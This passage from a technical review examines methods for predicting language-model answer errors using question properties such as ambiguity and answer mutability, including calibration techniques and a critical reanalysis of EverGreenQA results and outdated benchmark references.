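One AmbigQA question asks for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. Mafic rocks, such as basalt, dominate the oceanic crust, and granite is the most common in the continental crust, so both answers count as right. Suppose a model's sampled answers are split between the two, its uncertainty score S is 1 (one standard deviation above average), and the classifier gives a probability a = 0.7 that the question is ambiguous. These numbers and the coefficients below are invented.

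The previous section's logistic regression with a product term can take this probability in place of a known group:

error logit = b₀ + b₁·S + b₂·a + b₃·S·a

The error logit is the log-odds of error, so the probability of error is 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). If the four coefficients are −0.5, 2.0, −0.2 and −1.8, a question that is certainly unambiguous (a = 0) has a logit of 1.5 at this score, or an 82% chance of error. The rock question has a logit of 0.10, or a 52% chance of error. At a low uncertainty score of −1, the adjustment instead raises the chance of error from 8% to 20%, because a low score is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the question is ambiguous.

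Suppose half the questions are ambiguous and scores of −1 and 1 are equally common in both halves. The best-fitting regression without the product term is then −0.27 + 0.97·S − 0.59·a, which gives the rock question a 57% chance of error. This regression captures only part of the difference in error rates between ambiguous and unambiguous questions. At S = 1, it predicts 67% error for questions known to be unambiguous, where the true rate is 82%, and 53% for those known to be ambiguous, where the true rate is 38%.

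Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones:

error logit = F₀ + η · Σ Tₖ(S, a)

where F₀ is a starting value, Tₖ the k-th tree and η a step size. A tree that splits on the property and then on the score can learn a different slope for each group without a hand-written product term. Trees with a single split can't. Fitting is cheap: Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, trained boosted trees within a few minutes even with embeddings of the question among the inputs.

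### Gated experts

Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one error predictor, or expert, for unambiguous questions and another for ambiguous ones, and mix their outputs:

error logit = (1 − a)·E_u + a·E_a

If the unambiguous expert gives E_u = 1.5 for the rock question and the ambiguous expert gives E_a = −0.5, the logit is 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the predicted error falls from 82% to 52%.

This matches the regression's result because multiplying out the formula with the straight-line experts E_u = −0.5 + 2.0·S and E_a = −0.7 + 0.2·S gives exactly the regression with the product term. Gating therefore offers something new only if the experts are more flexible than straight lines. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' system, the experts are neural networks that take one uncertainty score or all six.

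Mixing logits can also give a different result from mixing probabilities. If a question has a 70% chance of being ambiguous, and this chance adds no other information about errors, its probability of error should be 0.3 × 82% + 0.7 × 38%, or 51%. Mixing the logits gives 52%, a trivial difference. With more extreme experts, say E_u = 4 and E_a = −1, mixing the logits gives 62% and mixing the probabilities 48%. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities from a gated model should check its output and perhaps recalibrate it.

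### A penalty for ranking

A system that only has to decide which answers to reject needs a ranking, not probabilities. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' "selective" model adds a penalty proportional to the property:

R = e + λ·a

where e is the error logit without the property and λ sets the size of the penalty. The system rejects the answers with the highest R first. With e = 1.5 and λ = 1, the rock question scores 2.2. A second answer with e = 1.8 and a = 0.1 scores 1.9. Without the penalty the system would reject the second answer first, but with it the rock question goes first.

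That order may be wrong. In the invented example, answers to ambiguous questions with high uncertainty are more often right than their score suggests, so λ should be negative. With λ = −2, the rock question scores 0.10 and the other answer 1.6. Real datasets also differ in whether a model does better on ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B got 49.7% of the ambiguous questions right and 54.8% of the others. On NCQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, it got all the ambiguous ones right, because the grader accepted either answer, and 55.6% of the rest. The sign of λ has to come from graded answers, because it depends on accuracy at the same uncertainty score, which these overall figures don't show.

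If e is a straight-line function of S, the penalty can produce exactly the same set of rankings as a logistic regression without the product term, so it shares that model's weakness. In the published formula, R = −ĉ + λâ, the term −ĉ corresponds to e here. The paper calls ĉ an error logit, but its training loss raises ĉ for correct answers.

### A separate curve or cut-off for each group

The fourth method sorts questions into groups and fits a calibration curve to each:

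P(right) = g_z(confidence)

with g_z fitted only on graded answers from group z. A common choice is Platt scaling, a logistic regression with the logit of the model's confidence as its only input. With two groups and hard labels, this is once more the regression with a product term. The rock question would go into the ambiguous group, because 0.7 is above one half, and get that group's full estimate of 38%. Sorting throws away the classifier's doubt, which gating keeps.

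Much recent work on group-wise calibration uses the language of the question as the property. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 is well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, is overconfident in every language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) fitted a separate Platt curve for each of seven models in each language. AUROC for each model in each language stayed the same to four decimals, because an increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order. Fitting a curve to each group can therefore improve only how questions from different groups are ranked against each other.

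If the score is used only to decide whether to answer or abstain, each group can have its own cut-off on the raw confidence instead of its own recalibration curve. The two are equivalent when every g_z is increasing, because a threshold such as 90% on the recalibrated probability then corresponds to one raw-confidence cut-off in each group. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tried both on Laya, a model that makes decisions of fixed types, such as a choice between several options. Items were grouped by decision type and number of options, and the error target was 10%. With the original confidence, the model answered 6.9% of the items, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. With recalibration by group it answered 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong, and with separate cut-offs it answered 45.4%, with 10.3% wrong.

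Recalibration can't fix every confident mistake. In Laya's group with 11 or more options, 184 items had a confidence of at least 0.99, but only 82.1% of them were correct. Recalibration lowered their average confidence to 0.83 but did not separate the wrong answers from the correct ones.

### Multicalibration

A question can be ambiguous, about a changing fact and about an obscure subject at once. Fitting a separate curve for each combination of ten yes-or-no properties would require 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty. Multicalibration requires only that the scores be calibrated within each of the ten groups, which may overlap.

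Detommaso and colleagues, who applied the idea to language-model confidence, measure the error in a group g as the average of Δ², where Δ is the difference between actual accuracy and stated confidence among the group's answers at one confidence level. A score is approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

average Δ² in g < α / P(g)

where P(g) is the share of questions in the group and α a tolerance. Small groups get more slack. With α = 0.01, a group with half the questions may be off by about 14 percentage points, and one with a fifth of them by about 22.

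The basic algorithm rounds the confidences to a grid and finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest value of (share of answers) × Δ². It corrects the confidence of those answers and repeats until every group passes. Suppose a fifth of all answers concern changing facts and have a confidence of 0.70, but only 55% of them are right, so Δ is 0.15. The algorithm changes their confidence to 0.55, which lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.15², or 0.0045. It can overfit by correcting small sets of answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct larger sets, scale the confidences instead of shifting them, and stop when the Brier score on separate validation answers no longer improves.

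Most of the improvement in their results came from ordinary calibration. Averaged over four models on TriviaQA, it lowered the Brier score from 0.280 to 0.201, and their improved multicalibration lowered it further to 0.197. Across six datasets, the best method that used groups beat the best one without them by at most 0.0042. Logistic regression with one added input per group did about as well as full multicalibration, although it guarantees only that each group's average is right. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that earlier work on tabular data also found that multicalibration had limited effect.

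Fedorova and colleagues used question embeddings to form 27 to 42 overlapping topic groups per dataset. They found larger gains from these groups with Qwen3-8B.

| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One calibration for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibration by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |

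MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice exam questions, and PopQA contains short questions about people and things, many of them obscure. Grouping questions by topic lowered the Brier score by 7% to 23% compared with a single calibration. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that an extra group can help only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, and they show by example that even such a group can make the final score worse.

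The corrections did not always work on new questions. One topic-based calibration was fitted on MMLU, where the model gets 83% of questions right. On PopQA, where the model gets 21% right, this calibration worsened the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.468. It worked well on MMLU-Pro, which is more similar to MMLU. The calibration therefore needs to be fitted on graded answers to the kinds of questions users ask.

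### What the classifier's mistakes do

In the previous section's example, a classifier that assigned 80% of each group correctly kept only about a third of the gain in Brier score. If two groups are equally common and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right, a classifier that assigns a share r of each group correctly keeps (2r − 1)² of the gain, or 64% at r = 0.9.

Ambiguity classifiers are much less accurate than that. The ones Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.73 puts about 67% of questions in the right group, which leaves only a ninth of the gain. Using the classifier's probability instead of a yes-or-no label would keep about a sixth. This favours regression or gating over separate curves when the property is hard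 to predict.

If mistakes are related to errors, the damage can be greater. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a worst-case bound for classifiers in general:

error on true group ≤ error on predicted group + min( m, √(Brier score × m) )

Here m is the share of cases that the property classifier gets wrong, and "error" is the calibration error multiplied by the group's share of all cases. With m = 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.18, the added term is 0.10. If a fifth of questions have the property, dividing by 0.2 gives 0.50. Under this bound, confidences that are perfectly calibrated on the predicted group could still be off by up to 50 percentage points on the true group. A small set of human labels on graded answers would give a much more useful check.

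### Graded data and the choice of method

The table assumes two groups and one uncertainty score. The last two columns refer to the two cases in the previous section.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Accuracy differs at the same score | Score works in only one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no product term | 3 | yes | no |
| Logistic regression with product term | 4 | yes | yes |
| Gated straight-line experts | 4 | yes | yes |
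| Penalty | 1, after the error predictor | yes | no |
| Platt curve per group | 4 | yes | yes |
| Ten bins per group | 20 | yes | yes |

The regression without the product term is the natural choice when there is no reason to expect the score to work differently in the two groups. Estimating a difference in slope as precisely as a difference in accuracy requires about four times as many answers. With 1,000 answers, 30% of them wrong, and groups of equal size, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the difference in accuracy and about 6 points for the difference in how much the error rate rises from low to high scores. With 500 answers, a tenth of which have the property, the standard errors are about 7 and 14 points. A product term fitted on so little data could easily have the wrong sign.

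Binning needs even more data. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) sorts question–answer pairs into groups by their embeddings and suggests at least about 50 answers per bin within each group. At that rate, ten bins in each of two groups take 1,000 answers. Spreading 500 answers evenly over eight groups leaves enough for only one bin per group, so every answer in a group gets the same confidence regardless of its uncertainty score. To limit overfitting in small groups, the paper also offers a version that fits a smooth scaling curve before binning. A correction with a single multiplier per group needs far less data, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports stable results for Laya with ten items per group.

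At the other extreme, Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained neural experts on about 10,000 questions from AmbigQA and 62,000 from TriviaQA. They had only 234 questions from NCQA, and they advise caution about the NCQA results.

Where human grades are missing, Fedorova and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model as judge, but they warn that its standards may differ from people's. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that incomplete or indirect labels can sometimes replace clean ones when correcting a predictor. The tests used data such as census records, credit files and photographs, so it is unclear how well this would work for graded language-model answers.

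## Does it help to predict whether the answer changes over time?

Predicting whether an answer changes over time has so far done little to improve error prediction. The main evidence comes from Pletenev and colleagues, who write that a predicted probability of a stable answer "consistently improves" estimates of whether a language model is right. Adding this probability to their uncertainty estimators raises AUROC by about 0.006 on average, and one dataset accounts for all of that rise. In their benchmarks, many reference answers to questions whose answers change are also out of date, so the property may partly predict which correct answers the grader marks wrong.

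### EverGreenQA and its classifier

Pletenev and colleagues call a question evergreen if its correct answer stays the same over the years and mutable if it changes. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, contains 4,757 factual questions. About 3,300 are real queries to an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 1,449. GPT-4.1 also translated the questions from Russian into English and then into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese, bringing the total to 33,299 entries. Human checkers found only two minor mistakes in samples of the translations. Because a translated question is about the same fact as the original, the translations don't widen the range of facts the dataset covers.

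Trained linguists labelled the real queries, wrote their reference answers and checked GPT-4.1's questions and answers. A team lead checked each stage. The linguists generally treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. Words such as "current", "last" and "next" counted as signs of change, as did most superlatives, so "Which country has the longest railway?" is mutable. "Name the largest lakes on our planet" is an exception, classed as evergreen because nobody expects to discover a new largest lake. Such cases require judgement, and the paper does not report how often two linguists agreed.

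The paper's main text describes all 1,449 synthetic questions as evergreen, added because most of the real queries were mutable, but an appendix describes a mixture of evergreen and mutable questions. If they were all evergreen, a classifier could do well partly by recognising GPT-4.1's style.

EG-E5, the classifier trained on these labels, builds on the multilingual text encoder E5-Large. It has an F1 of 0.906, averaged over the seven languages and weighted by the size of the two classes, compared with 0.637 for a random baseline. Style alone can't explain this result, because EG-E5 also does well on FreshQA. Pletenev and colleagues used FreshQA to choose among versions of the classifier, but a version trained without it still scored 0.83 on it.

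EG-E5 mistakes evergreen questions for mutable ones twice as often as the reverse. It misclassifies questions with superlatives in both directions, labeling "What is the oldest currency?" as mutable and "What is the biggest star in the sky?" as evergreen. It also labels a question about the number of works Stephen King has written as evergreen, although King is still alive and could write more. Because it has no access to the current date, it labels "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" as mutable.

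False alarms matter most where mutable questions are rare. EG-E5 flags only 6% of TriviaQA questions as mutable. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the evergreen questions, about half of its flags would be mistakes.

### How much do uncertainty scores already reflect change?

Models may be less certain about questions whose answers change over time. Konovalov and Khamadeev (2025) explain in *Evergreeness of questions indicated LLM's self-knowledge* that a model's training text names different people as president of the United States, so its answers about the current president may be inconsistent. If changing answers affected models only in this way, the uncertainty score would already contain most of what the evergreen label could add.

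Pletenev and colleagues measured how uncertainty relates to whether a question is evergreen or mutable, using 200 questions of each kind and 11 open models. The correlation between uncertainty and the label ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 for perplexity and from 0.17 to 0.35 for mean token entropy. The paper doesn't state which label it codes as 1, but presumably higher uncertainty goes with mutable questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in their error-prediction test, both correlations were 0.33. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 for telling mutable from evergreen questions, so the scores do distinguish the groups, but far from perfectly.

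The figures hardly support the paper's further claim of a weak trend towards stronger correlations in larger models. In the Llama family, the correlation with perplexity falls from 0.33 at 8 billion parameters to 0.20 at 70 billion, and among the Qwen models the middle size has the highest correlation. The paper's appendix also reports no clear relation between model size and how well uncertainty predicts the label.

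A model can also give an outdated answer with high confidence. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of six models to detect facts that had changed since the models were trained. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on new facts, while methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The probe's direction in the hidden states was almost perpendicular to the directions that predicted correctness or uncertainty.

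This is the best evidence that information about change could improve an uncertainty score. However, the probe predicts only whether a model's knowledge of a particular fact is out of date, while EG-E5 predicts whether the answer is the kind that changes over time. A question about who is president is mutable even if the same person has been in office since before the model was trained.

### Thirty comparisons

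For the error-prediction test, Pletenev and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 500 questions from each of six datasets without consulting any documents. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD mostly ask for a single fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several facts. The five uncertainty estimators were EigValLaplacian, lexical similarity, maximum token entropy, mean token entropy and SAR.

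For each estimator, they trained one error predictor on the estimator's score alone and another on the score plus EG-E5's probability that the question is evergreen. Each predictor combines the best two of seven kinds of classifier (see the previous section). Five estimators and six datasets give 30 pairs of results for each metric. The table shows how many AUROCs rose, fell or stayed the same to two decimals, and the average change in AUROC and PRR.

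| Estimator | AUROC rose | AUROC fell | Tied | Mean AUROC change | Mean PRR change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigValLaplacian | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.020 | −0.017 |
| Lexical similarity | 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| Maximum token entropy | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.002 | +0.013 |
| Mean token entropy | 4 | 0 | 2 | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| SAR | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.020 |
| All | 17 | 7 | 6 | +0.006 | +0.003 |

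PRR rose in 14 pairs, fell in 9 and tied in 7. AUPRC rose in 10, fell in 12 and tied in 8. AUROC and PRR rose more often than they fell, but the gains were not consistent. Mean token entropy was the only measure whose AUROC never fell, and most of its average gain comes from SQuAD, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. On the other five datasets, its AUROC rose by an average of 0.006.

Many of these changes are too small to interpret. On SQuAD, with 500 answers, about 17% right, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. On MuSiQue, where only about 11% are right, it is about 0.04. The standard error of the difference between two predictors is usually smaller, because both are tested on the same questions. Even so, 8 of the 17 rises are just 0.01, the smallest change that two decimals can show.

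Within a dataset, all five estimators use the same questions and the same evergreen probabilities, so the 30 pairs are not independent. If they were, 17 rises and 7 falls would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Averaged across the five estimators, AUROC rose on three datasets and fell on three.

Fitting the error predictors adds more noise. Adding the evergreen probability to SAR on TriviaQA lowered its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.66 and its PRR from 0.60 to 0.46. An extra input can't remove information from the score, so a loss this large must come from overfitting, an unlucky choice among the seven classifiers, or chance in the test questions. The same causes can also produce gains. Pletenev and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, but their table doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds.

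### Counting winners

Pletenev and colleagues base their claim of consistent improvement on a different count. They identified the highest score for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and metric, and in 16 of them that score came from a method that used the evergreen probability.

This count favours the evergreen methods because there are more of them. Six methods use the evergreen probability, either by itself or with one of five uncertainty estimators, and the other five use an estimator alone. If all 11 were equally good and differed only by chance, an evergreen method would still come first in 6/11 of the comparisons, or about 10 out of 18.

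Six of the 16 wins are on AUPRC, which has serious problems. Another three are ties with a plain estimator (AUROC and PRR on TriviaQA, and PRR on HotpotQA). In the 12 comparisons on AUROC and PRR, the evergreen methods therefore won seven outright, tied three and lost two. Chance alone would give them six or seven wins.

Comparing only the best scores also misses cases where adding the evergreen probability made an uncertainty estimate worse. On MuSiQue, it lowered the AUROC of maximum token entropy from 0.64 to 0.55 and that of EigValLaplacian from 0.57 to 0.50. MuSiQue still counts as a win for the evergreen signal because SAR improved from 0.64 to 0.67.

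### The gain on SQuAD

The whole average gain in AUROC comes from SQuAD. The five estimators' AUROC rose by an average of 0.058 on SQuAD and fell by an average of 0.005 across the other five datasets. Yet the model's accuracy on the two kinds of question shows that the property should help least on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Evergreen: right | Mutable: right | Share mutable | AUROC of the label alone | Mean AUROC change |
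|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.9% | 34.4% | 18% | 0.52 | −0.020 |
| TriviaQA | 66.1% | 58.1% | 6% | 0.51 | −0.002 |
| SQuAD | 17.1% | 16.8% | 12% | 0.50 | +0.058 |
| HotpotQA | 36.7% | 28.2% | 10% | 0.52 | +0.006 |
| MuSiQue | 11.3% | 8.0% | 17% | 0.52 | −0.018 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.8% | 34.2% | 0.1% | 0.50 | +0.010 |

The first three columns of figures come from Pletenev and colleagues, and the fourth is derived from those three columns. The accuracies are probably based on more than 500 questions per dataset, since 0.1% of 500 is less than one question.

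A yes-or-no evergreen label could therefore reach an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.52 by itself. The evergreen probability scored about the same, between 0.47 and 0.52. Pletenev and colleagues report up to 40% higher accuracy on evergreen questions, but this is a relative difference, equal to 3.3 percentage points on MuSiQue. If a similar gap remained among answers with the same uncertainty score, then by the earlier formula, q(1 − q) · d², the label would improve the Brier score by less than 0.001 on every dataset.

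The property might still help if the uncertainty score worked much better on one kind of question than on the other, but this can't explain the rise in AUROC on SQuAD from 0.56 to 0.70. In about 78% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both questions are evergreen, so a yes-or-no label can't change the order within the pair unless it reverses how the predictor uses the score. If the AUROC within those pairs is also 0.56, then even a label that put every other pair in the correct order would bring the total to only 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.22, or about 0.66.

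Something else must have contributed. The predictors trained on token entropy alone may have fitted badly, which would have left more room for improvement. SAR alone reached 0.67 on SQuAD, so the combined methods were only slightly better than the best plain estimator. EG-E5's probability may also reflect other features of the question, such as its topic or wording. A control using an unrelated property predicted from the same text could distinguish these explanations. Pletenev and colleagues checked one alternative, question complexity. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of a sample of evergreen questions as simple, against 65.5% of the mutable ones, which is too small a difference to matter much. However, the sample came from EverGreenQA, not from the six benchmarks.

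The property could still be useful outside such benchmarks. Most of the real queries in EverGreenQA were mutable, compared with at most 18% of the questions in any of the benchmarks. A chat assistant could therefore gain more from the property if its accuracy differed substantially between mutable and immutable questions at the same level of uncertainty.

### Something is wrong with AUPRC

Pletenev and colleagues also report that the evergreen probability alone "performs exceptionally well on AUPRC", with the top score on four datasets. But the AUPRC figures don't fit the AUROC figures. On SQuAD, two evergreen methods have an AUROC of 0.70 but an AUPRC of 0.12. About 17% of the answers are right and 83% wrong, so the chance-level AUPRC is about 0.17 for right answers and 0.83 for wrong ones, and 0.12 is below both.

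Wrong answers can't be the positive class here, because 83% of the answers are wrong, and with that many positives even the worst possible ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.64. If right answers are the positive class, an AUROC of 0.70 would normally go with an AUPRC of about 0.33. Reversing that ranking would give about 0.11, which is close to the reported value. Both estimates assume bell-shaped scores. The same problem appears on HotpotQA, where the plain estimators have AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.69 but AUPRCs of only 0.21 to 0.23, although about 36% of the answers are right.

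AUROC and AUPRC both changed in 18 of the 30 pairs, and in 15 of those they moved in opposite directions. AUPRC rose most for EigValLaplacian on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 0.26 to 0.52, while AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

The most likely explanation is a mismatch between labels and scores, such as using the probability of error to rank correct answers. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the evaluation code could confirm it. The numbers are the same in the first version by Pletenev and colleagues, from May 2025, and in the peer-reviewed conference version from November.

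If the scores are reversed, a high AUPRC is a sign of a poor ranking. An uninformative score has an AUPRC near the share of right answers, while a good ranking in reverse has a lower one. On TriviaQA, for example, the evergreen probability has an AUPRC of 0.65, and about 66% of the answers are right. Its AUROC there is 0.47, the lowest of all 11 methods. Its AUPRC is the highest on TriviaQA and three other datasets, and on two of those three its AUROC is also the lowest.

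Tied scores might explain its AUPRC of 0.72 on Natural Questions, though reversal doesn't. About 39% of the answers there are right, and its AUROC is 0.50. If a predictor gives every answer the same score, a common way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve joins the curve's two ends with a straight line, which gives (1 + 0.39)/2, or about 0.70.

Pletenev and colleagues take the high AUPRC to mean that the model is likely to answer an evergreen question correctly, while its success on a mutable question is harder to predict. They repeat on their conference poster that models are "much more likely to know the answer" to evergreen questions. But the model got most of the evergreen questions right only on TriviaQA. It got 83% of them wrong on SQuAD and 89% wrong on MuSiQue.

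### Outdated reference answers

Even the small accuracy gaps between evergreen and mutable questions may not reflect what the model knows, because reference answers can go out of date. One Natural Questions item asks which city will host the next Winter Olympics, and its reference answer is Beijing. When Pletenev and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, the correct answer was Milan, so a model that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

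Their other examples range from scheduled changes to unexpected ones. SQuAD's reference answer for the number of teams in the Greek Super League is 18, but by 2025 there were 14. TriviaQA gives Dominic Grieve as Attorney General for England and Wales, but Richard Hermer held the post in 2025. SQuAD gives Nigeria as Africa's largest economy, but the 2025 answer was South Africa.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often benchmark reference answers are outdated. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, searched the web for current answers, and compared these with the reference answers. By July 2025, 24% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions were outdated, as were 37% in TriviaQA. In a manual check of 105 answers from the search, about 90% matched the evidence found.

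They also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Pletenev and colleagues used, this happened on 11.4% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 12.4% of those in TriviaQA. Both rates exceed the accuracy gaps between evergreen and mutable questions on the same datasets, which are 5.5 and 8.0 percentage points.

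Giving the model credit for those answers would raise its accuracy on mutable Natural Questions from about 34% to 46%, above its 40% on evergreen ones. This estimate is rough because the two papers select changing questions differently. Outdated references can also inflate measured accuracy, because a model gets credit for repeating an old fact. But Jiang and colleagues found that models' answers matched current facts better than they matched the references in 70% of model-benchmark combinations, so outdated references usually lower measured accuracy overall.

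The problem also affects tests that give the model a passage containing the answer. With such passages, accuracy on mutable HotpotQA questions rose from 28.2% to 72.7%, and the gap with evergreen questions shrank from 8.5 points to 1.9. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that retrieval generally helps more on mutable questions. But if the passages are as old as the reference answers, the model can score well by copying an outdated fact.

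Jiang and colleagues saw this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with passages. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the references. When given the passages, it agreed with current facts 12.2 points less often.

An error predictor trained on such marks may learn to predict errors on mutable questions because the grader marked correct answers wrong, and to rate outdated answers as reliable because the grader marked them correct. A gain in AUROC would then partly measure how well the property predicts grading mistakes. Elbadry and colleagues' probe detects outdated answers, which are the errors most important to catch, but an old benchmark may count them as correct.

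A better test would use reference answers that were valid on the day the model answered. EverGreenQA would have been a good choice, since linguists had recently written or checked all its answers, and its 1,270 test questions include some whose answers change over time and some whose answers don't. Pletenev and colleagues used it to test the classifier and to measure correlations with uncertainty, but not to test error prediction.

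### What counts as a changing fact?

Evidence about changing facts also depends on how researchers define a changing fact. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets that define it differently. DYNAMICQA counts how often editors changed a fact on Wikipedia. MULAN uses the type of relation in Wikidata, a database of facts, so who holds an office is mutable but a person's place of birth is not.

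The first definition includes many facts that don't really change. In DYNAMICQA, 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts have an edit count of two, only one more than static facts have. Some of these edits may be corrections or different names for the same thing. The dataset can classify a film's director as a changing fact.

The differences in accuracy and confidence between fixed and changing facts depend on which of the two definitions is used. In MULAN, Llama 2 Chat correctly answered 56.2% of questions about facts with a single fixed answer and 38.6% of those about mutable facts. In DYNAMICQA, the scores were closer, at 23.0% and 17.7%. The base version of Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.36 for fixed facts and 0.18 for mutable ones in MULAN. In DYNAMICQA, that probability was slightly higher for changing facts, at 0.23 compared with 0.21 for fixed ones.

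The evidence from semantic entropy is also unclear. In DYNAMICQA it was higher for temporal than for static facts in all three models tested, but only slightly in two of them. The difference was larger for Llama 2, at 17.3 for temporal facts and 15.2 for static facts, but the original study's value for static facts was about 17.7, which would remove the difference. When the models received a passage about the fact, semantic entropy was slightly lower for temporal facts. Dey and colleagues saw no trend.

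A property based on MULAN's definition could therefore improve error prediction more, because the accuracy gap is much larger, but the model's confidence already reflects some of that gap. Results for one definition also can't be assumed to hold for the other. The original DYNAMICQA study concluded that outside information changes a model's answers less easily for temporal facts, while the MULAN study concluded the opposite. Dey and colleagues reproduced both findings on the original datasets, but neither held in general. When they tested Google's Gemma 3 models on MULAN's facts, mutable facts were easier to update than fixed facts with a single answer only at the middle of three model sizes.

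### How often the answer changes

A yes-or-no label treats a share price and the name of a president as equally mutable. For error prediction, what matters is whether the answer has changed since the model learned it. If changes come at random, once every m months on average, the chance that a fact learned t months ago is out of date is

P(outdated) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

If a model's knowledge is 18 months old, the probability that an answer has since changed is nearly 100% for answers that change monthly, 26% for those that change every five years, and 5% for those that change every 30 years. EverGreenQA would label the first two cases mutable, even though the first answer is almost certainly outdated and the second is probably still correct.

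*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) provides finer labels in RecencyQA, a dataset that sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to those that never change. It also separates 2,910 stationary questions, whose answers always change at about the same rate, from 1,121 non-stationary ones. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the games but not between them.

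Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. In a check of 240 questions, the label matched the majority choice of three human annotators 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighbouring class also counted. The stationarity labels matched 78% of the time. If the 13 classifications differed at all, the question could not count as stationary, even when three other models had judged it stationary. Some questions labelled non-stationary may therefore just be hard for Llama to classify.

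Predicting the rate of change is much harder than predicting whether an answer changes at all. The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B with a few examples in its prompt, chose the labelled class for 52% of the questions and the labelled or a neighbouring class for 79%. Llama produced the labels, so these figures measure agreement with another model more than accuracy about the world. Most mistakes were off by one class, but even that can matter, because two-year-old knowledge is much more likely to be outdated if the answer changes "within a few years" than if it changes "after many years".

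Non-stationary questions are a particular problem when a property is predicted from the question alone. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions with two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. Gemma was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right with both for only 15% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%, so Gemma evidently often kept the same answer when the situation changed. A classifier like EG-E5 receives only the question, so it has to give the same probability in both situations.

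## Does it help to predict whether the question is ambiguous?

Knowing whether a question is ambiguous improves error prediction a little. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues gave their strongest error predictor the human ambiguity labels from AmbigQA, its PRR rose by about 0.02 on average across five language models. They also report gains of more than 0.10 on AmbigQA and TriviaQA, but only for predictors that start from a single uncertainty estimator. Those gains come mainly from predicted ambiguity and are much smaller with true labels, so the prediction probably contains information about errors that is mostly unrelated to ambiguity.

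### Several right answers

Suppose a user asks a model to name a princess in the film *Frozen*. If the model knows the film well, it may answer Elsa about half the time and Anna the other half. A sampling-based estimator would give a high uncertainty score, even though both answers are right. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from the question, and more knowledge would not remove it. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic.

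Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two with a formula:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over distinct answers and p* is the true distribution. The cross-entropy on the left side is the total uncertainty. The entropy of the true distribution, H(p*), is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence, which measures how far p is from p*, is the epistemic part.

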